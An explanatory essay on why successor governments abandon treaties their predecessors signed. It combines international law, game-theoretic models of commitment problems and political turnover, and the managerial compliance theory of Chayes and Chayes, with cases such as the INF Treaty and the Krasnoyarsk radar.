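# International agreements and changes of government: why successors abandon what their predecessors signed

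## What governments sign and what their successors inherit

International agreements are promises between states. Many run for decades or have no end date, while the governments that make them often last only a few years. This mismatch can cause trouble even when every party behaves honestly.

Suppose two neighbours, Arden and Belmar, each own 300 medium-range missiles. Arden's president offers to scrap 200 and never again hold more than 100, provided Belmar does the same. This is a real concession, because Arden's generals had counted on those missiles to protect an ally further along the coast. Belmar accepts, both legislatures approve, and inspectors from each side count the other's launchers twice a year and find nothing wrong. Then Arden's president loses an election. The winner campaigned on standing by the ally, thinks the cap is a mistake and wants the missiles back. Arden now has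 a government that would not have signed the agreement, even though Belmar has not cheated, no new weapon has appeared and nobody disputes what the text means.

### The state's duty and the government's choice

In international law, the treaty still binds Arden under its new president. The rule is *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept". Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main treaty about treaties, requires parties to perform every treaty in force, and do so in good faith. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty.

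A new government is bound by its predecessor's treaties because the party to a treaty is the state, not the cabinet that negotiated it. Fitzmaurice (1959) gave the classic explanation in *Fourth report on the Law of Treaties*, which he wrote as special rapporteur to the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law. He argued that a government is only the state's agent and must carry out the state's treaties whether it took office before or after they were concluded, and whether it came to power by election or coup. This is much as a company still owes its debts after the board hires a new chief executive.

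Fitzmaurice's text was a rapporteur's draft, not law, but its reasons are useful, and he took some of them from older authorities. If a change of regime cancelled a country's treaties, its partners would have a motive to meddle in its politics and block any change that threatened their rights. A state could also escape an unwanted obligation by reorganising its own government, so few countries would sign long-term treaties. Fitzmaurice allowed a rare exception where the subject of the treaty itself disappears, as when two kings promise to protect each other's thrones and one kingdom becomes a republic. He did not excuse a party from performing a treaty because it had come to feel that the treaty was unfair or harmful to its interests, which is the only justification Arden's new president has.

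Human rights law contains a stronger version of the same idea. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, holds that the covenant's protections belong to the people living in a territory, who therefore keep them through a change of government and even the break-up of the state.

None of this physically prevents Arden from rebuilding its missiles. A state acts only through agents, so its performance depends on the government in office when performance falls due. Simmons (1998) observed in *Compliance with International Agreements*, a review of the research, that agreements can impose short-term burdens and that central enforcement is unlikely. Fitzmaurice thought that weak enforcement between states probably gave governments a special duty of good faith, but this relies on the very people who may not want to perform. If Arden rebuilds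 its missiles, it incurs legal responsibility and Belmar can demand redress, but no central authority will enforce that demand. Arden may not need to break the law, since most modern treaties contain a clause that lets a party leave. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, insists on distinguishing such lawful exit from breach.

Simmons reports that even Hans Morgenthau, a leading figure of the realist school, which explains world politics by power and interest, conceded that states had mostly observed international law. He attributed this to converging interests or the balance of power. If he was right, the good general record is weak evidence that the duty to keep treaties carries weight in Arden, where interests no longer converge. The record is also hard to quantify because, as Simmons points out, nobody can say how many occasions for compliance there have been.

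### The forms an agreement can take

What a successor inherits depends partly on how far its predecessor got in the treaty process. If a treaty requires later approval, *signature* shows that a state is willing to continue the process but does not yet bind it to the terms. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the signatory must still refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. If Arden's president had lost office at that stage, the successor would have inherited little more than this interim duty.

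*Ratification* is the act by which a state, after signing a treaty, accepts it as binding. The interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires, though many routine bilateral agreements take effect on signature alone.

A *binding treaty* is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whether it is called a "convention", a "protocol", an "agreement" or something else.

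American usage is narrower. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a report for the US Congress, reserves the word "treaty" for agreements that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the Senate consents. An *executive agreement* binds the United States under international law as a treaty does, but the president makes it without that Senate vote, relying on an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. By the estimates Mulligan cites, more than 90% of American international agreements are executive agreements.

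A *non-binding political commitment* is a promise that creates no legal duty and relies on its moral and political weight. The standard example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made pledges on borders and human rights. The International Law Commission is now working on a definition. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reported the drafting committee's provisional wording, which describes a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. Whether a document is binding depends on the participants' intention rather than its title, so a "memorandum of understanding" may turn out to be binding.

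### The commitment problem

Arden's agreement is in danger even though the law is clear and the agreement takes the strongest form available. The difficulty is a *commitment problem*: a party cannot make a believable promise today because it, or whoever replaces it, will prefer to act otherwise later. Arden's first president was sincere but could decide what Arden did only while in office. Belmar needed a promise about the years after that, and nobody in Arden could give one.

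Commitment problems can arise without a change of government. Simmons notes that decision-makers can have time-inconsistent preferences, meaning that they favour the long-term course when they plan and the short-term one when the time comes to act. A finance minister, for example, may promise a balanced budget and then want to spend more before an election. The problem in Arden comes more specifically from *political turnover*, the replacement of one government or leader by another, by election or other means.

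A strict definition of "compliance" helps show exactly where the agreement fails. Simmons adopts the political scientist Oran Young's definition, under which a party complies when its actual behaviour conforms to the behaviour the agreement prescribes. Arden complies by holding no more than 100 missiles. Passing a law that orders the army to scrap missiles is implementation, and the treaty's effectiveness depends on whether it makes war less likely. Parties can comply fully with a badly designed treaty that does nothing for peace.

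Compliance also means different things at different times. *Ex ante compliance* is whether the signing government, at the time of signing, wants the terms carried out and expects that they will be. *Ex post compliance* is whether the government in office when the terms fall due decides to carry them out.

Suppose Arden's first government valued Belmar's cap at 10 and its own cap at −6. The agreement was worth 10 − 6 = 4 to that government, which wanted it carried out and, with a comfortable lead in the polls, expected it to be. The deal therefore passes the ex ante test. The new government also values Belmar's cap at 10, but it cares more about the distant ally, so it values Arden's own cap at −14. The same agreement is now worth 10 − 14 = −4 and fails the ex post test. The only change was in how much weight Arden's government gave to one of its aims. The text and the missiles' range stayed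 the same, and Belmar kept its word.

Arden's new government places a negative value on the deal, so it would give up Belmar's cap altogether to be rid of its own. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, the usual model of broken agreements, in which each side values the deal but is tempted to cheat while the other complies.

A state can fail the ex post test without a dramatic exit from the agreement. Simmons remarks that states often make their conduct deliberately ambiguous or slow. A reluctant government in Arden, for example, could delay inspectors' visas for a year before it built anything.

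In what follows, "ex ante" always refers to the judgement of the government that signs an agreement, and "ex post" to the decision of the government that must perform it. Some sources use the terms for distinctions that do not concern who is in office. Mulligan records American lawyers calling an agreement "ex ante" if Congress authorised it in advance and "ex post" if Congress approved it after the president had signed. Helfer applies the terms to exit clauses, arguing that an easy way out persuades more states to join ex ante but tempts them to leave ex post, when the terms become burdensome.

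Helfer's point about exit shows that states have less reason to invest in complying now if they fear their partners may quit later. Belmar's 200 missiles, once scrapped, are expensive to replace. A cautious government there might have destroyed them more slowly, or asked for a smaller deal, because of Arden's opinion polls alone.

### New leaders and new goals

Many successors want what their predecessors wanted, so an election does not always put a country's treaties at risk. If Arden's president had died in office and the vice-president who negotiated the cap had taken over, the value of the agreement would still have been 4. It would also have been 4 if the opposition had won the election over pensions and shared the old government's view of missiles.

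The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) shows the difference over a longer period. President George H. W. Bush signed it in December 1992, and Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama kept it through three changes of party. Donald Trump, who had campaigned against it, then forced a renegotiation. *Re-election and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2018) listed NAFTA, the Paris climate agreement and the nuclear deal with Iran as arrangements that a successor might not honour. A researcher who counted only changes of president would find four successors and one renegotiation, and might think turnover fairly harmless. Counting only presidents who took office opposed to the agreement would give a much higher rate, though from a single case.

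Goals can also change while the leader stays in office. Helfer includes shifts in the preferences of domestic interest groups among the reasons states have left treaties, and such shifts can change a sitting government's position as well as bring in a new government. Arden's first president might have won the election and then adopted the opposition's view under pressure from arms makers and friends of the ally. The result for Belmar would be the same. A change in what the government wants puts an agreement at risk. An election is one common cause of such a change, and outsiders can foresee it more easily than a sitting leader's change of mind.

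### Four accounts of what keeps an agreement alive

Scholars disagree about what, if anything, would hold Arden's new government to the cap. The *managerial* account, developed by the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, holds that persuasion, negotiation and positive incentives do more than punishment to make states comply. The political scientist George Downs and colleagues replied with the *enforcement* account, which holds that agreements demanding real sacrifice need penalties. For Arden, this means the penalty for abandoning the cap must exceed the 4 the new government would gain. In the *electoral* account, which Buisseret and Bernhardt set out as a game, both countries bargain before the vote, knowing that one government may soon lose office and that whatever they sign will be the starting point for any renegotiation. The *institutional* account holds that Arden's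 legislature, courts and organised interests can make a reversal slow or expensive, and that the first president may have signed partly for that reason.

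## How a successor's exit differs from defection in a prisoner's dilemma

Most theory about why states keep agreements starts from the temptation to cheat, which is not the danger Belmar faces. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, observed that a single model of this temptation, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, had largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. Inspections and the threat to stop cooperating are good remedies for cheating, but they do little about a government that would rather have no agreement.

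### The temptation to cheat

With new numbers for the missile cap, measured in value per year, a state that shows restraint loses c and its partner gains b. If both states respect the cap, each gets b − c, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one does, it gets −c and the state that builds missiles gets b. This is a prisoner's dilemma when b > c > 0. Whatever its partner does, a state gains c by dropping its own restraint, but if both do so, each gets 0 instead of b − c.

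In a single round, both states cheat. Repetition can change this. Suppose that each state respects the cap as long as the other does, and abandons it for good after the first breach. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's, somewhere between 0 and 1. A state that always complies gets

(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

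A state that cheats gets b this year and nothing afterwards. Complying is at least as good if (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to

δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 4 and c = 2, the threshold for δ is 0.5. A government with δ = 0.9 gets 2/0.1 = 20 from complying and 4 from cheating, so it complies. One with δ = 0.4 gets about 3.3 from complying and 4 from cheating, so it cheats.

In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) derives the same kind of threshold for climate treaties. Governments too impatient to meet it can still sustain an agreement by promising smaller emissions cuts.

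So far, a state that cheats has always faced punishment. But a state usually knows more about its own conduct than its partners do, which is why Dai thinks monitoring is needed. *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad 2024) adds a chance that a breach goes unnoticed. In the missile example with δ = 0.9, cheating for a year brings an extra 2 and puts at risk a future worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Inspectors therefore need to catch only one breach in nine to deter cheating.

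This reasoning assumes that the victim of a breach survives to punish it, which is reasonable for most treaties. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), imagines an exception: two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated interaction doesn't help them cooperate, because whoever is shot can't retaliate.

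### A successor that does not want the agreement

Suppose Arden's opposition now wins, and the new government values Belmar's restraint less and finds its own more burdensome, so for Arden b = 2 and c = 3. Belmar's values stay at 4 and 2. Mutual restraint is now worth 2 − 3 = −1 a year to Arden, compared with 0 for no agreement.

The threshold c/b is now 1.5, which no discount factor below 1 can reach. The more patient the new government is, the worse staying in the agreement looks. Staying for ever is worth −1/0.1 = −10 to it at δ = 0.9, compared with −2 at δ = 0.5. Belmar can still threaten to end cooperation for good, but the threat doesn't deter Arden's government, because it wants cooperation to end.

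No other threat Belmar could make within this game would keep Arden in the agreement either, because Arden gets at least 0 by never restraining itself, whatever Belmar does, while staying gives it −1 a year. On the original terms, only a penalty from outside the game prevents an open exit, and it must lower Arden's payoff by more than c − b = 1 for every year Arden stays out. Lost trade or aid might do this. A single fine would have to exceed 10, the discounted total of Arden's losses from staying.

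Arden and Belmar could also agree on new terms, since the cap is still worth 2 a year to Belmar. Suppose Arden accepts only 60% of its old restraint, and its costs and Belmar's benefits shrink in proportion. Arden then gets 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 and Belmar gets 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, so both prefer the lighter deal to none. The range of such deals is narrow here, and none would work if the successor disliked the cap much more.

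Better monitoring does not make Arden's new government want to stay in the treaty. If inspectors catch it building missiles and Belmar responds by tearing up the treaty, that frees Arden from an obligation worth −1 a year. Monitoring does help if there is also an outside penalty for leaving. A government that can hide its missiles for a year gets 2 that year and delays the penalty, so at δ = 0.9 the penalty needed to keep it in compliance rises from 1 a year to about 1.33.

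A successor will not always withdraw openly. Arden's new government still values Belmar's restraint at 2, so it would do best by cheating in secret for as long as it could. It may still withdraw openly because it cannot hide 200 missiles, wants to stay within the law, or promised voters it would leave.

Both cases can be called commitment problems. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell calls the prisoner's dilemma a classic commitment problem, since the players end up with an outcome that both like less than another they could have had. But if two cheating governments end up at 0, both would rather have kept the cap, whereas if Arden's new government leaves, only Belmar would.

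### What expected turnover does to willing governments

A hostile successor can damage an agreement before taking office. Suppose again that two governments both want the cap, with b = 4 and c = 2, and that each year a hostile government comes to power in Arden with probability p. That government leaves the agreement openly, both sides stop restraining themselves at once, and the cap never returns.

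Let V be the value of the agreement to Belmar while Arden's friendly government is in office. It consists of this year's b − c, plus the discounted value of still having the agreement next year:

V = (b − c) + δ(1 − p)V, so V = (b − c)/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

Cheating now still brings b. The condition for complying becomes

δ(1 − p) ≥ c/b.

The risk of turnover has the same effect as impatience. With δ = 0.9 and p = 0.3, the left side is 0.63, above the threshold of 0.5, and the agreement holds. With p = 0.5, it is 0.45, and the agreement fails. Belmar then values the cap at about 3.6, less than the 4 it can get by cheating today. The same calculation applies to Arden's friendly government, because it too expects to lose the agreement. The two governments therefore fail to sustain an agreement they both want, because Arden may later elect a government that would abandon it.

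The danger grows if both countries hold elections. Suppose Arden and Belmar each have an independent 0.3 chance of a hostile successor. The agreement would survive if only one country faced that risk. With both facing it, the chance that neither gets a hostile successor is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and 0.9 × 0.49 = 0.44, which is below the threshold.

Whether the successor leaves openly or cheats in secret also affects whether Belmar has reason to keep the agreement. Suppose Arden's hostile government cheats for a year before Belmar finds out. Belmar restrains itself that year and gets nothing in return. At p = 0.3, expecting this instead of an open exit lowers the agreement's value to Belmar from about 5.4 to 3.9, just under the 4 it could get by cheating first.

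These are high risks for a single year. A p of 0.3 means that the agreement lasts a little over three years on average, and few countries have a hostile opposition so close to power all the time. The model also assumes that no one can influence p. In *Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation*, Conconi and Sahuguet (2009) let politicians act on their wish for re-election, and find that cooperation can then be easier to sustain between politicians with renewable terms than between rulers who live for ever. The chance of losing office therefore need not harm an agreement. It does so here because the successor wants something different. Models with elections, which belong to the electoral account, allow governments to bargain with the prospect of such a successor in mind.

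### Shifting power with constant goals

An agreement can also fail because one side becomes stronger. Fearon's best-known argument about commitment concerns this case, and he deliberately excludes the kind of change in motivations that caused the trouble in Arden. In his models, states understand each other perfectly and "motivations never change".

Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide something worth 1 a year, such as the revenue of a port. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10. If they fought this year, the declining state would have a 70% chance of winning, but its chance falls to 30% from next year on. The winner takes everything, and war costs each side 1.

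If the declining state attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, the rising state will next year demand as much as it can without provoking a war, leaving the declining state with 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, or 1.8 discounted to today. Even if the rising state also hands over all of this year's revenue, the declining state gets only 2.8 by waiting, so it attacks.

Both states would prefer a permanent split, with 70% going to the declining state and 30% to the rising one, over fighting now. The split is worth 7 to the declining state and 3 to the rising one, while fighting is worth 6 and 2. But the rising state cannot credibly promise to keep to the split, because next year it will be able to demand more. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, not a future attack.

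In general, according to Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), bargaining breaks down in this way when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the *bargaining surplus*, which is what remains of the total after each side receives what it could secure by fighting. In the example, the rising state could secure 2 by fighting this year and 6 by fighting next year, or 5.4 after discounting, so the shift is 3.4. The surplus is 10 − 6 − 2 = 2. If the same shift had been spread over many years, each step might have been smaller than the surplus, and peace could have survived.

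Powell also applies the condition to first strikes. A gunslinger who lowers his gun to talk gives the other man the chance to shoot first, which is a sudden shift in power.

Turnover can produce such a shift. *Wars of Succession* (Wolford 2018) describes a foreign state that expects a hawkish leader to replace a peaceable one. It attacks while the peaceable leader is still in office, to fix a settlement that the hawk would otherwise reopen. Belmar's problem could take this form if Arden's opposition would also be better at fighting. The causes are still worth distinguishing, because Arden's new government wants to leave even though the balance of missiles has not changed, whereas Fearon's rising state would demand more under any government.

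### One government at two dates

The economists Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a plan can fail even when a single policymaker knows what its actions will do and has a fixed objective on which everyone agrees. Stokey points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (2003) that the result holds even in a society of households with identical tastes.

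Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there, and announces that it will not pay for dams. Suppose houses on the plain bring their owners 3 more than houses elsewhere, dams cost 5, and floods would do 8 in damage without dams. If nobody builds on the plain, society gets 0. Once the houses stand, dams give 3 − 5 = −2 and no dams give 3 − 8 = −5, so the government builds dams. People foresee this and move in. Society ends up with −2, even though the government made the best available choice at each date and its goals never changed.

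This is time inconsistency, and it does not result from short-sightedness. Kydland and Prescott treat a change of administration separately, as a change in the objective that immediately alters people's expectations.

They propose making rules hard to change except in emergencies. Congress might, for instance, set tax and monetary rules that take effect only after two years. A government deciding two years ahead cannot give in to today's temptation, and it may welcome the restriction. The same delay restrains Arden's new government much less. If Arden must wait two years before leaving the cap, it loses 1 in the first year and 0.9 in the second. It would lose 10 by staying for ever, so it will give notice on its first day to limit the loss to 1.9.

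In practice the two problems can overlap, because turnover can make a government time-inconsistent. In Harstad's model of domestic politics, a party gets more from public money when it controls the spending. If it values a dollar spent in office at twice a dollar spent by its rivals, and has an even chance of being in office in any future year, it discounts all future spending by an extra quarter. It therefore wants later governments to spend more on the climate, for example, than it will spend now, but if it is re-elected it will postpone the spending again. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, argue that such governments may sign treaties partly to control this tendency. Their argument belongs to the institutional account.

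### Telling the causes apart

The four causes tend to leave different traces, and each has its own remedy.

| Cause | What has gone wrong | Usual visible sign | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation to cheat | A government values the agreement but gains by breaking it while its partner complies | A secret breach, followed by denial | Monitoring, backed by the threat to end cooperation |
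| Changed preferences | The government in office no longer values the agreement | Open exit, often after a campaign promise | An outside penalty larger than the cost of staying, or new terms |
| Shifting power | Goals are constant, but one side will soon be able to demand more | Open demands from the rising state, or an early attack by the declining one | A slower shift, or a third party able to guarantee the deal |
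| Time inconsistency | One government with constant goals prefers a different action once the time comes | Repeated delays and exceptions by the government that made the promise | Rules that are slow to change |

States also break agreements because the text is ambiguous or because they lack the means to comply, which are the main causes in the managerial account.

Some cases are fairly easy to classify, such as the United States' exit from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. The president had campaigned against the deal, and international inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept within its limits. The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is much harder to classify.

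The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987 and gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each country inspected the other's sites until 2001, when the inspection period ended. In July 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave. It gave formal six-month notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

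The American account of Russia's conduct fits the first row of the table. Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some types of missile, and at shorter range from a mobile launcher. By combining the two sets of tests, Russia could develop a banned weapon while each test looked legal. Secrecy makes more sense for a state that wanted the missile and also wanted the Americans to remain bound, since a state that only wanted to leave the treaty could have given notice.

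But Russia's goals may also have changed. Vladimir Putin complained in 2007 that other countries were acquiring such missiles while Russia could not. Mikhail Gorbachev had taken a very different view in 1987. Like Arden's successor, Russia may have disliked the agreement but still preferred to cheat while its partner complied.

The American exit from the INF Treaty is ambiguous for a different reason. In the repeated game, a government that catches its partner cheating stops cooperating, and this punishment looks the same as the exit of a government that never liked the treaty. The Obama administration accused Russia of cheating but stayed in. The Trump administration inherited the accusation and left, which suggests that preferences mattered. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser at the time, had called for withdrawal as early as 2011, before the public accusation. But by 2017 American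 officials were saying that Russia had deployed the missile and not merely tested it, so the two administrations were responding to somewhat different facts. In December 2018 NATO's members, many of which wanted the treaty to survive, endorsed the finding that Russia was in breach.

The balance of power had also shifted, because China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. Trump said in October 2018 that the United States would develop such missiles unless both Russia and China agreed to stop. If he meant that condition, Russia could not have saved the treaty just by destroying its new missile, although Washington's formal ultimatum that December demanded only that Russia return to compliance.

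Most plausibly, Russian cheating gave the United States a lawful and widely accepted reason to withdraw from a treaty that some of its leaders already wanted to leave. Inspectors allowed to examine the Russian missile might have settled the argument about its range, but they could not have changed China's arsenal or what the new government in Washington wanted.

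## The managerial account: Chayes and Chayes on why states comply

If Belmar asked how to keep Arden's new government in the missile agreement, most of the answers so far would involve a penalty. Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, thought that penalties received far too much attention. In *On Compliance* (1993), they argued that states generally mean to keep their treaties, and that most lapses have causes that discussion, money or better drafting can remove. They expanded the argument in a book, *The new sovereignty* (1995), adding that treaties rarely authorise sanctions, that states rarely use the authority when they have it, and that sanctions are unlikely to work when used.

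### A working assumption

Chayes and Chayes began with the claim that nobody could know how often states comply. The legal scholar Louis Henkin had written that almost all nations keep almost all their obligations almost all the time. Others repeated the line for years without offering evidence, and it is hard to see what would count as evidence. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but never Turkey or Jordan, and a researcher has no clear way to decide how many acts of compliance to count for the countries it did not invade.

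The opposite claim, that states keep agreements only when doing so serves their interests, is no easier to test. Modern realists count a state's reputation and the benefit it gets from other parties' compliance among its interests, so almost any kept agreement can look self-interested afterwards.

Chayes and Chayes treated the two views of state behaviour as assumptions and chose the more useful one. Someone who assumes that states are always calculating will try to improve compliance with military or economic sanctions, which are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Someone who assumes that states generally tend to comply will look instead at treaty drafting, reporting and dispute settlement. Most diplomats already work on the second assumption.

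Chayes and Chayes did not say that a propensity to comply would decide any particular case. That limit is reasonable in a general theory, but Belmar is worried about a single case, its neighbour with 300 missiles.

### Routine, interests and norms

Chayes and Chayes offered three grounds for their assumption, one of which is efficiency. Governments are short of time and staff, so they do not reconsider every treaty every year. Unless there is convincing evidence that circumstances have changed, they save effort by following the existing rule instead of working out the costs and benefits again. Bureaucracies also follow standing procedures, and a ratified treaty becomes one of them. Officials who dislike it usually argue about what it means, and anyone who proposes to violate it outright has to do a lot of persuading.

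States also have an interest in complying, because they need not sign treaties that do not suit them. Chayes and Chayes thought that negotiation can change a government's view of its interests as well as record them. Before the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, the State Department drafted the American position, and the Departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other bodies had to clear it. Such work brings out longer-term interests that daily policymaking neglects.

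Drafting an agreement also gives officials a personal stake in it. According to the trade lawyer Robert Hudec, meetings of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) resembled a reunion of its drafters for most of its first decade. They would have been embarrassed to break rules they had helped to write. This loyalty weakens as the drafters retire, and a new government can replace the most senior of them in its first week.

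The last reason Chayes and Chayes gave for expecting compliance is the norm that states must obey their treaties. They illustrated it with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted defences against each other's long-range missiles. They argued that without the treaty, a Soviet defensive system would have led to a limited American countermeasure. The same system built in breach of the treaty would have provoked hostility "across the board" and put cooperation at risk for years. Their best evidence that states feel obliged to comply was the care they take over drafting, which would be wasted if nobody felt bound by the result. A realist could reply that careful wording is still useful because it makes a breach easier to identify and punish.

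A more damaging objection came from George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who suspected that states comply so readily because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. Crossen (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum*, put them at the opposite end of a range of theories from Chayes and Chayes.

### Breaches without bad faith

Chayes and Chayes accepted that states sometimes break treaties deliberately, especially when circumstances have changed greatly since signature. They thought this happened infrequently, and proposed three more common causes of noncompliance.

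Ambiguity is the cause most familiar to lawyers. In the Nixon years, American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese competition, but GATT prohibited import quotas. The administration's lawyers therefore devised an arrangement under which Japanese companies "voluntarily" limited their sales to the United States. Washington imposed no quota, though the companies had reason to expect one if they refused, and lawyers could argue either way about whether this broke the agreement. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 filled two or three pages and the later START treaty on strategic weapons was as thick as a telephone book, but more precise drafting does not always help, because detailed rules create loopholes of their own.

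Other governments lack the capacity to comply. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting pollution means controlling power stations and drivers, which takes laws, inspectors and money. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances required its members to report their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Four years after it was signed, only about half had fully done so. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help.

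The third cause is time. Large social and economic changes are slow, so a treaty judged soon after signature may look worse than it is. Negotiators often plan for this by starting with light duties and adding to them. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required only cooperation and research on the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol then called for CFC consumption to fall by half by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to end it by the same date.

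Chayes and Chayes compared these causes to legal defences. If the state has acted in good faith and the other parties accept its excuse, strictly speaking it has not violated the agreement. Arden's new president could use none of these defences, because the number 100 is not ambiguous, Arden is able to scrap missiles, and it had already done so when the government changed.

Chayes and Chayes thought wilful breaches like Arden's were infrequent, a view they based mainly on general familiarity with foreign affairs. They also cited a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty theoretically interesting cases in two centuries in which the United States faced an inconvenient commitment and seriously considered whether to comply. But the survey covers only one country, and if nobody can count compliance in general, nobody can say what share of the failures is deliberate.

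### How much non-compliance a treaty can survive

Chayes and Chayes thought that treaties work much like speed limits on many American highways, where traffic moves about ten miles an hour over the limit and the police let it pass. The aim is to keep violations at an *acceptable level*, one that still protects the treaty's purpose. Politics sets this level, which varies by treaty and over time. A late report on a minor matter may bother nobody, but a breach by a major power may threaten the whole treaty. They expected treaties to have something like a tipping point, beyond which violations could cause collapse, but thought that most states would keep complying while violations were well below it.

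To address the causes of noncompliance, Chayes and Chayes propose better procedures for settling disputes over ambiguous terms, and technical and financial help for states with weak capacity. Transparency, which lets states see what others are doing, makes national policies more likely to move towards the agreed standard. A treaty can also change without formal amendment, which is slow and which any dissatisfied party can block or avoid. The members of the International Monetary Fund, for example, gave its governing board the power to interpret the fund's founding agreement, and the board used that power to decide whether loans could carry conditions. Other treaties put technical rules in an annex that the parties can alter by vote.

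Chayes and Chayes called the combination of these methods "jawboning". Other states ask a suspected violator to explain itself, then examine the explanation in private talks and public meetings. If the problem was a misunderstanding or a lack of means, the discussions should reveal it, and the parties can fix it. If it was neither, the violator runs out of excuses until it must either conform or openly defy the treaty. Chayes and Chayes believed that even powerful states find this very uncomfortable.

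Their main example was a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help guide a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet Union had earlier placed some radars as far as 400 kilometres from its border, arguably too far. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to go further. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and pointed north-east across Siberia.

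Soviet officials said that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty permitted. American officials rejected this and raised the matter for years, sometimes at the highest level. They also made progress on future arms agreements depend on resolving it. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout. Late in the Reagan administration, officials debated whether to call the radar a "material breach", the legal term for a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend a treaty, but they never seriously pursued withdrawal. Chayes and Chayes argued that the United States held back because the radar, though a flagrant violation, did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would build a missile defence.

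The case supports their view that a treaty can survive a serious breach and that pressure short of withdrawal can end one. It is weaker evidence that persuasion alone works, since Moscow also stood to lose the new agreements it wanted. American intelligence found the radar in 1983, and the Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989, four years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. His interest in arms control may have mattered as much as six years of American argument, so the breach may have ended partly because a successor wanted the treaty more than his predecessors had.

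### Where changes of government fit in

Chayes and Chayes's discussion of time covers transition periods, obligations that grow in stages, and human rights treaties whose ideals may take decades to realise. In all these cases the state is moving towards compliance, if slowly. The discussion does not cover changes in political preferences. A state that has elected opponents of the treaty may be moving away from compliance, and more time would then make its compliance worse.

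Chayes and Chayes did touch on changes of government. Governments spent more than ten years negotiating the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, until a new American administration found the result unacceptable. Chayes and Chayes used this to show that powerful states carry extra weight in negotiations, and did not discuss what it implies for treaties already in force. They also conceded that a state's incentives when it must carry out a treaty may differ from those it had when it signed, a gap between ex ante and ex post compliance. They answered that a treaty leads other states to expect compliance, and that any later government has to take those expectations into account.

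In one of their examples, a change in domestic politics helped compliance. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but nobody could easily check what a captain did in mid-ocean. In 1978 governments adopted a rule that new tankers must have separate tanks for ballast water, which port authorities could inspect, and compliance came close to 100%. Chayes and Chayes linked the new rule partly to the growing strength of environmental groups within member countries, and to oil companies that had stopped siding with the shipping industry. Domestic politics could also shift the other way and weaken a treaty, but they did not pursue that possibility.

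Chayes and Chayes's theory mostly doesn't cover withdrawal. In a footnote, they observed that a state that uses a treaty's exit clause does not violate the treaty, although it may weaken the arrangement. By this standard, Arden would be in full compliance if its president gave proper notice, waited out the notice period and then rebuilt 200 missiles.

Chayes and Chayes's three grounds for compliance may still restrain a hostile government, but how far depends on whether it objects to the treaty's burden or to its purpose. A government that objects to the burden wants what the treaty is meant to achieve but thinks its own share of the burden is too large, while one that objects to the purpose would not want that result even if it had to contribute nothing.

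### Officials, budgets and habits

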